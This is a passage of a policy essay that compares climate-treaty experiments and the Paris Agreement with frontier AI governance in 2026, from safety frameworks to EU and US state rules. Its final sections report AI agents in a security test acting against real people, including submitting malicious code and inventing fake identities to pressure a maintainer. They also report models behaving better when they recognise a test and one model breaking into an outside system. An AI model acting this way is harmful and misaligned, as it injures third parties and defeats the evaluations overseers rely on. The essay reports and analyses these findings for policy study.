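Those students knew exactly where the danger began, but *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports what happened when players did not. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each, which stood for ordinary emission cuts, and up to ten more at €1.00 each, which stood for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, whoever bought it. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.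 Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

An equal share of the 150 chips costs each player €6. A player who leaves out the five expensive chips saves €5 but loses €15, so cheating doesn't pay if the others contribute their share. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes such an agreement as one that nature enforces. Groups avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games, including all ten in which the size of the loss was uncertain. In both failures, a single player had broken a pledge.

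In the other 20 games, a spinning wheel set the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 chips after the students had bought theirs. Within that range, each extra chip raised the chance of safety by only one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, so nobody had a selfish reason to pay €1.00 for it, although it was worth €2 to the ten players together. The students proposed an average target of about 167 chips and pledged about 16 each, but bought about eight each. Sixteen groups bought too few chips to have any chance of safety. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and they also fell short.

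*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) examines how precisely the tipping point must be known. 500 students played the same game with five different ranges.

| Threshold (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that made sure of safety | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15 if it is the deciding one | 8 of 10 | 98% |
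| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | None | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, where a chip's value falls below its €1.00 price. In theory, this happens when the range of possible thresholds is 15.8 chips wide, or about 5% either side of the average. One estimate cited in the study puts the threshold for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The current concentration is roughly 430.

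### What a warning can do

Climate scientists hope to detect signs of an approaching tipping point and so narrow the range in which it could lie. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested whether this would help if the news was bad. Their 750 participants played a ten-round game in groups of five, with 40 tokens each. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, and learned halfway through that it was between 145 and 155.

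The warning had some effect. All of the warned groups went on to contribute at least 100 tokens, compared with 80% of the groups that received no warning, but only 36% of the warned groups reached 150. They had contributed about 60 tokens by the time of the warning, so they needed 90 more, and the rules allowed them at most 100 in the remaining rounds, which left almost no room for anyone to hold back. Even among groups that knew from the start that the threshold was exactly 150, which required three quarters of everyone's tokens, only 64% succeeded.

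### Local or global punishment

Punishment might keep a group cooperating when fear of crossing the threshold does not. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, by Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013), compares two ways of organising punishment in a mathematical model. A population of 100 actors meets in groups of four. A group is safe if at least three members each contribute a tenth of their wealth. Otherwise all four risk losing the wealth they have left. Some actors also pay a small tax to support an institution that fines those who don't contribute. Over time, actors tend to copy whoever is doing better.

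A global institution needs a quarter of the whole population to pay its tax, while a local one needs one payer in a group of four. When the actors put the risk of disaster at 20%, groups reached their goal 0.05% of the time under a global institution and 56.6% under local ones. Once a global institution has made nearly everyone contribute, the people who pay for it are worse off than those who contribute without paying, so they stop paying, the fines stop and free riding returns. At a perceived risk of 50%, the choice hardly matters, with success rates of 95.3% and 97.6%.

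In this model each group of four averts its own disaster, whereas countries share one climate. Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, addressed this difference in an experiment with 396 students. Groups of nine had to collect €180 together, and in some sessions they played as three teams of three that could fine one another. The teams fined one another in nearly every round, but the groups collected no more than those without fines. Each fine applied to the whole team, including members who had paid their share, and those members then paid less.

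Rewards did better. When the experimenters paid each player up to €8 if the team reached its own target of €60, groups divided into teams collected significantly more than undivided groups. But the undivided groups had no bonus, so the comparison can't separate the effect of small teams from the effect of the money. The fines also differed from those in the model, where groups punish their own free riders.

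Students playing for a few euros are a poor stand-in for governments. Hurlstone and colleagues admit that it is extremely difficult to match the numbers in such games to the real negotiations, so the games can't show how likely a climate agreement is. The differences between treatments apply better to governments, because they depend on what an extra unit of effort is worth to whoever makes it, which governments also have to consider. Real governments also have tools that the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games lacked, such as trade restrictions, but they answer to voters and industries that would lose from the cuts.

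### Kyoto and Paris

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments gave up on negotiating one another's emissions limits. Each government writes its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. Governments also report their emissions, and every five years they hold a global stocktake, which measures their collective progress and is meant to inform the next pledges. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023. The agreement looks much like the experimentalist cycle because it combines a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C with free choice of methods, reporting, review and revision.

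Sabel and Victor think the likeness is superficial. In Boston Review, they argue that the Paris Agreement's rulebook makes intrusive review impossible, and that it organises information by country although the useful experiments take place in sectors such as steel or shipping. They do credit the agreement with one essential function, allowing governments, firms and campaigners to punish laggards in its name. But the agreement itself imposes nothing on a country that breaks its pledge. Its compliance committee is not allowed to punish, and its stocktake adds up everyone's efforts without judging any one country's. Any penalty default has to come from outside the agreement, from someone willing to bear the burden of imposing it.

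The results look like those of the games with an uncertain threshold. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares what countries promise with what the Paris goals require. In its 2026 report, described in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), it estimated 2025 emissions at the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, and concluded that warming will exceed 1.5°C. To keep the peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2035. Their pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% if they kept them all.

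Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports estimated warming this century of 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had estimated 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges and the same 2.8°C under current policies. The gap between pledges and current policies has therefore narrowed, mostly because the pledges have become weaker.

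One reason is the United States, which has abandoned the pledge it made in 2024 under President Biden (Harlan, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, 2026). It was the major exception to a slowdown in emissions growth across the G20 in 2025, after a cold winter and a surge in electricity demand from AI data centres. Its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the underlying UN climate convention is due in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026). The Paris Agreement penalises neither step.

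The remaining parties can't easily repair the agreement, because they decide by consensus. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that their November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its planned political "pact". The parties also failed to agree on what pledges should contain or how to make decisions, and postponed both questions to the next conference. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung say the pact collapsed because the EU insisted on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels.

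They also report developing countries' complaints about the EU's carbon border charge, which is the nearest thing to a working penalty default on climate. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods pay for the emissions from making them, less any carbon price paid abroad. An exporter can lower the charge by proving that its plant is cleaner, so the measure partly avoids the fault of the fines in Milinski and Marotzke's experiment. But the charge applies only to goods sold to the EU, so it barely affects a country that burns coal in its own power stations and sells Europe little steel.

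### California's cars and cheap solar panels

Sabel and Victor place their hopes in smaller arrangements, and their favourite American example is the California Air Resources Board. Federal law lets California, with federal permission, set stricter car standards than the rest of the country, and lets other states copy them. In 1990 the board, concerned mainly with smog, required the largest manufacturers to make 2% of the new cars they offered in the state emission-free by 1998 and 10% by 2003, although no manufacturer had such a car ready to sell in quantity.

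A panel of battery experts reported in 1995 that the technology would not be ready, and the board dropped the early quotas but kept the one for 2003. After manufacturers sued, it revised the 2003 quota too, giving partial credit for very clean petrol cars and hybrids. Companies that fell short could buy credits from those with a surplus, and these sales gave Tesla valuable income in its early years. By 2022 the board felt able to require that 35% of new cars of model year 2026, and all of them by 2035, be electric, hydrogen-powered or plug-in hybrids.

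The political scientist Jessica Green objected that the board could experiment only because it had already won its fight with the car companies. In their reply, also in Boston Review, Sabel and Victor point to decades of contention in which the board proposed standards and revised them as views of what was feasible changed. They add that most of the industry opposed decarbonisation until about 2010, but that by 2020 many companies were competing to build electric cars.

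Both sides can find support in later events. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission for the 2035 rule, and California sued. The fight was evidently not over, as Sabel and Victor would expect. But the board's threat to the manufacturers had always depended on a power that others could take away, which is closer to Green's point. Sabel and Victor also cited a November 2020 vote by Arizona's regulators for fully clean electricity by 2050 as proof that interests can shift, but the regulators abandoned the plan in January 2022.

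The companies' change of mind has outlasted some of the rules because batteries became cheap. Between 2010 and 2024, the cost of lithium-ion battery packs per unit of energy fell by more than 90%, and the cost of solar power fell by about as much. Germany paid generous prices for solar electricity from 2000, China built the factories, and California created demand for electric cars, all without a treaty to organise them. According to UNEP's summary of its 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind have continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Growth in emissions has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since.

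The threshold games fix the price of a chip, so they leave out how falling costs change the incentives. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer. If the expensive chips cost less than that, each player would profit from buying them as long as the others did too. Below €0.05, each would profit whatever the others did, and the problem of coverage would disappear. By lowering costs, decentralised experiments can make free riding less attractive, which a treaty without penalties can't do.

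Progress has been slow, though. Electric cars took about three decades to go from California's first quota to the mass market, and the world's annual emissions rose by more than half in that time. Steel, cement and aviation still lack clean methods that are cheap enough to spread without pressure. The record is also better evidence for variety than for the full experimentalist cycle. California's board reviewed and revised its goals, but Germany and China did not review each other's solar policies.

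### Ostrom's case for not waiting

Elinor Ostrom argued from 2009 that it was a mistake to wait for a global treaty. Many of the actions that cause warming are local, and so are some of the benefits of stopping them. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city that replaces old buses gets cleaner air. As Milinski and Marotzke recount, she thought that such actions by many households, firms and towns could reduce emissions substantially and spur governments to act together. But she did not think local action was enough, and she listed weaknesses including free riding, inconsistent policies, and emissions that move to places with laxer rules.

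A 2015 review by Andrew Jordan, Dave Huitema and colleagues found that the growth of climate initiatives by cities, regions and firms matched many of her predictions but not all. It is harder to establish whether the initiatives reduce emissions, because a city that joins a climate network may have been planning the same measures anyway.

National policies are easier to check. In 2024 Annika Stechemesser, Nicolas Koch and colleagues examined 1,500 climate policies that 41 countries had adopted between 1998 and 2022, and looked for sudden drops in emissions that the policies could explain. They found 63 large reductions, totalling between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most came from combinations of policies, such as a subsidy together with a carbon price. Letting countries choose their own policies therefore did produce differences that others can learn from, as experimentalists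 say it should. But outside researchers had to make the comparison, 26 years after the first policies were adopted, and even the higher figure is only about 3% of one year's emissions.

### When one country can change everyone's climate

Some proposed climate technologies reverse the problem of coverage, because the danger is that one country does too much. In the best known, a form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had a similar effect, cooling the earth by about half a degree for a year or two. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost an average of $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years, which dozens of governments could afford.

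The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem. Suppose three countries would like to cool the planet by 0.2, 0.5 and 1 degree, and each can spray but none can remove what another has sprayed. The planet will cool by 1 degree, because the first two have no reason to spray and no way to stop the third. Any resulting change in rainfall would affect all three. An agreement among most countries to limit spraying would achieve little, whereas one to reduce emissions would still do some good.

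Chiara Armeni's *Global Experimentalist Governance, International Law and Climate Change Technologies* (2015) examines how well the model of De Burca and colleagues suits international law on these technologies. The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, shows both the attraction and the difficulty of applying the model. Its parties changed it in 2006 to allow the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed. In 2008 they agreed that fertilising the ocean with iron, which grows plankton that absorb carbon dioxide, should be allowed only for legitimate research. Two years later they adopted a procedure for assessing proposed experiments. They then had a provisional rule, room for local trials and a common review.

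The agreement on iron was not legally binding. In 2012 a private company put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada. The parties adopted a binding amendment the following year, but it takes effect only after two thirds of them accept it, and by 2025 only a handful had.

Solar geoengineering also makes it hard to keep trials bounded. A balloon that releases a few kilograms of particles can show how they behave in the air without doing lasting harm. It can't show what a full programme would do to the climate, because ordinary variation would hide the effect. If the world's average temperature varies by about 0.1°C from year to year, then to detect a cooling of 0.01°C with reasonable confidence, researchers would need to compare 800 years of spraying with 800 years without it. To detect 0.1°C they would need eight years of each, but a trial of that size would already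 affect everyone. In 2010 Alan Robock and colleagues concluded that nobody can test the method's effect on the climate without full-scale use.

Stopping can also be dangerous. The particles fall out within a year or two, while the carbon dioxide stays, so if a programme that had offset a degree of warming for decades ended suddenly, most of that warming would occur within several years. A government that began a trial and then disliked the results could reverse it safely only while the cooling was still small.

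For such a technology, the suitable default to set in advance is a ban that governments lift for approved research, as the London Protocol's parties intended for ocean iron fertilization. The ban would need to cover every country able to fly the aircraft. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it.

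## The rules for frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI has no counterpart to the London Protocol. Developers work under an EU law, a few American state laws and policies they wrote themselves. Government institutes also test some of their models by agreement. Most of these arrangements rely on the safety framework, a document in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023, and legislators have since made them compulsory.

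### One company's framework, version by version

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels. A model moved up a level when it crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the company then needed stronger protections. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if these protections weren't ready. Staff were to test for the thresholds every three months, and sooner if the computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold.

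| Version | Main change | What prompted it | Tighter or looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Testing every six months instead of three, and more exact thresholds | A year's experience, including one round of tests that finished three days late and a worry about rushed testing | Looser on timing, tighter on definitions |
| 2.1, March 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research | The need to state what would require protections beyond level three | Tighter |
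| 2.2, May 2025 | Level three security no longer has to stop certain insiders from stealing a model | The first use of level three was days away | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause alone, but regular public risk reports and a published safety plan | Ambiguous test results, slow governments and rivals who would not pause | Looser on stopping, tighter on reporting |

Eight days after version 2.2, Anthropic applied the level three protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its staff had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but they could no longer rule it out. In effect, the company took on the burden of proving that the model was below the threshold before it could omit the protections.

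Version 3.0, however, removed the most important promise, a pause that had been set in advance as the default. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world is no safer. This is the coverage problem again, and it's a serious argument. But Anthropic had set the default itself and could remove it without the agreement of any regulator or peer.

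Other developers have similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks.

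### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes such risk if training a model took more than 10^25 calculations. Legislators left the details of these duties to a code of practice.

According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting from July 2024, appointed by the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. More than 1,400 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part, sending in over 1,600 written comments. The experts finished on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. A company that signs it agrees to do the following:

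1. It writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its models haven't reached, and estimates when they will reach it.
2. Before releasing a model, it assesses four listed risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and any others it identifies.
3. It goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria, with a safety margin. Otherwise it restricts or withholds the model, or adds protections and assesses it again.
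4. It sends the AI Office a report on each model, and for its most capable models it normally updates the report at least every six months.
5. It reports serious incidents within a set time of learning that its model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.
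6. It reassesses the framework every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines it, such as a near miss.

The code includes the precautionary principle. Signatories recognise that when the data don't yet allow a full assessment, they should consider where AI development is heading. But each company defines what counts as acceptable risk, so two signatories can reach different decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply.

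Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan as saying that the code goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance in another way, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information.

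The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for regular reviews and, in rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. Such updates will be hard to impose because the Commission will share any new text with the signatories and invite them to sign again, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

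The chairs also wrote that nobody at the AI Office had the job of watching the frontier of AI development, and asked for a unit to do it. They thought the limit of 10^25 calculations would soon cover far too many models, since they had written the chapter for five to 15 companies. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, counted about 33 models above the limit when the code came out. The limit was still the same in July 2026.

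### The first enforcement

The Commission could not punish anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission says the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough.

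The AI Office used these powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

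By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. This is unclear because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still used for research and development before release. Signatories of the code promised to manage risks during development too, so on a narrow reading of the law, a company could break that promise without breaking the Act.

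The AI Office has few people for this work. The chairs wanted 100 staff in its safety unit alone. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) describes the unit as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has since gained a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser and a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had also asked for.

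### California, New York and Illinois

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model, and regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company.

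"Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the law's list involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Each year, starting by January 2027, a state department must advise legislators on whether to update the definitions.

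New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The law is still stricter than California's in its deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

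California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. A developer with revenue of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million by the EU for one infringement, so the American laws depend much more on publicity. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026).

### Institutes that test by agreement

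Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023. Their staff test models, often before release, with the companies' permission, but neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model or delay its release. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute, has still hired well enough that the chairs of the EU code cited it to the Commission as an example.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". Prović notes that this will complicate its relations with the AI Office.

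In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network of ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore but not China. Now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, it works on common methods for testing models and documenting the results. Its members have tested the same models together to see whether they get the same results. This is useful groundwork because comparing regimes requires common measures. But the members do not compare their rules, and they have no duty to change anything at home as a result of the joint work.

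### June 2026

In early June 2026 Anthropic released two models with strong hacking abilities, Mythos 5 and a restricted version for the general public, Fable 5. Bailey, writing for the think tank AEI, recounts what followed. Within days the Trump administration ordered the company to immediately cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later.

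By mid-July, officials had not publicly explained why they issued the order or why they ended it. Anonymous sources pointed to Amazon's discovery of a way past Fable's safeguards. Bailey objects that the same weakness existed in less capable models on sale since October 2025. He calls the episode "vibe policymaking", with no clear standard, public explanation or predictable process.

His article is an opinion piece, and officials may have had secret intelligence that justified the order. That would answer the complaint about the reason but not the one about the process. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, even a request for documents must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Developers in the United States had no comparable notice of what would lead the government to intervene or what they could do to satisfy it.

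The order showed that the US government can stop a model within days, which the EU has never tried to do. But it isn't the penalty default that American policy lacked, because parties cooperate under a penalty default when they know how to avoid it. Developers who receive an order without a stated reason learn to fear the government, and perhaps to consult it, but they don't learn which risks to reduce.

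### Is this experimentalism?

The political scientist Ben Crum thinks that the AI Act, at least, is best understood this way. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), he argues that the Act won't spread through the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's term for the way strict EU product rules spread around the world because companies find it cheaper to make one version for every market and other governments copy the rules. He gives two sets of reasons.

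AI's risks are too uncertain for anyone to write a finished standard, and companies want some regulation because it makes customers trust their products. Users can also swap one model for another, and sellers can adapt their applications to each country, so sellers don't have to apply EU rules everywhere. The EU's AI Act contains few concrete rules apart from a list of banned uses. It mostly requires companies to document and justify what they do, and leaves the standards for later. It also divides supervision between national authorities, which oversee high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. Crum expects regulators elsewhere to borrow parts of the Act, and the EU to borrow from them.

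The order of events supports him. Companies wrote the first frameworks in 2023, the EU's experts turned them into a detailed code in 2025, California made its own version compulsory less than three months later, and New York then copied California. Prović, an official at the AI Office, likewise sees the code more as a way to give existing international norms legal weight than as an attempt to export new ones.

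His account of the market fits applications better than frontier models. Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide in June because it could not separate one group of users from another. Companies can block countries more easily than nationalities, but they usually train one model for the whole world. An assessment they make for the AI Office therefore also covers the model that Americans use.

The two strategies are also weaker evidence than Crum suggests. They apply to different things, unlike the methods of Europe's river authorities, so comparing their results won't show which works better, and one has barely started. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems in July 2026.

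A more basic challenge comes from lawyers who think the code's drafters had no right to experiment. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), Martin Ebers objected to how the third draft was written. Article 56 of the Act allows the AI Office to invite interested parties to help, he argued, but contains no real rules for how they should do it. The European Parliament had no meaningful part, and academics led the work, many of them without legal training. Ebers also found that the draft created new duties, such as having outsiders assess the riskiest models before release, although the Act requires only that companies test them. He argued that the EU treaties allow the Commission to carry out a law but not to add to it.

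The Commission answers that the code imposes no obligations, since companies can comply in other ways. That is formally true, but companies that decline to follow the code can expect closer attention. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary on an earlier draft, also points out that the code is closely tied to enforcement. The final version keeps the duty that Ebers criticised but softens it, because a company can do without an outside evaluator if it justifies the exception.

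If Ebers is right, the EU's version of the cycle is missing part of its last step, because the code's drafters may revise only the methods and any change to the goals has to go through the legislators. There may be good democratic reasons for this. Still, the limits are somewhat flexible. Crum finds no mention in the Act of AI as a threat to human existence, yet the drafters relied on a non-binding introductory passage of the Act to make loss of control one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

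Crum also applies a weaker test for experimentalism than its founders do. He looks for open-ended rules and regulators who learn from each other, and finds both. De Burca and colleagues require all five steps, including a review in which peers compare results. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) find in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that the Act has many provisions for learning but lacks a technical basis for passing evidence from companies up to the people who could change the rules. Signatories do have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, but its job is to make sure they apply the code consistently, which was also the aim of the committees of financial regulators before 2008. The companies' detailed reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so rivals see at most a summary.

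| Step | What fills it in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A broadly shared view of the problem | The EU code's drafting, the Seoul promises, the institutes' network | **Empty** between the West and China, and between Washington and the developers |
| 2. A framework with open-ended goals | "Acceptable" systemic risk in the EU, "catastrophic risk" in California | A goal that all jurisdictions share |
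| 3. Local units with discretion | Company safety frameworks | Nothing |
| 4. Reporting and peer review | Reports to the AI Office and to California, and to New York from January 2027 | **Empty**: no peers compare the results |
| 5. Regular revision | Model reports every six months, frameworks every year, the EU code every two years | **Empty**: no revision based on a comparison of results |

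## Whether frontier AI meets the six conditions

Whether frontier AI meets the six conditions depends on the kind of harm. Misuse is deliberate harm that a person does with an AI model's help, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a pathogen. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, in the worst case in ways no one can stop. Slow social harm builds up over years of ordinary use, for example when beginners can't find the jobs where they would have learned a trade.

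| Condition | Misuse | Loss of control | Slow social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signals | Many for hacking, few for biological weapons | Yes, but tests reveal less as models learn to recognise them | Many, but hard to attribute to AI |
| Bounded trials | Yes for models that companies host, no for published ones | Only while the model can't get out | Yes |
| Timely revision | Yes for safeguards, doubtful for laws | No, if the danger is only a few years away | There is time, if governments use it |
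| Advance default | Partly, in the EU | No | Partly, and less urgent |
| Independent errors | Partly | No | Yes |
| Full coverage | No | No | Not essential |

### Early signals

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of seven models on simulated computer networks. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to see everything the models could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

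The incident has most of what makes a near miss useful. It did little damage, security staff noticed it and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and AISI published an account a week later. But a near miss is a warning only if its cause also operates elsewhere. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) set out to check this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

They first restaged the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulated environment. Separately, they asked it what the attack would do. With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would do harm and was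 out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They then ran eight models through 100 new scenarios of the same kind, all simulated.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
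| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it met or expected obstacles, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5 gave the right reasons, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests.

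Suppose, for example, that a model attacks in 30% of the tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects one test in ten, testers measure an attack rate of 27%. If its successor has the same inclinations but recognizes 99% of tests, they measure 0.3%, a ninetyfold drop even though the actual danger hasn't changed.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely for that reason. The researchers advise evaluators to count such attacks as evidence anyway, because models can also mistake real things for simulated ones. In July, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated.

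The weakest part of the record is how long some warnings went unnoticed. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found out only in August, because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones. AISI therefore ran its July test without knowing of the January break-in. AISI admits that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved, and knowing about the break-in might have prompted it to do so sooner.

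There are early signals of loss of control, more than regulators had for ozone, but the best tool for finding them is getting worse. Early signs of misuse depend on the weapon. Hackers often fail and leave traces, while someone trying to make a pathogen in secret may leave none before an outbreak. Signs of slow social harm appear in employment figures, school results and doctors' surgeries, but AI's effect is hard to separate from other causes, and a similar difficulty helped the tobacco industry for decades.

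### Bounded trials

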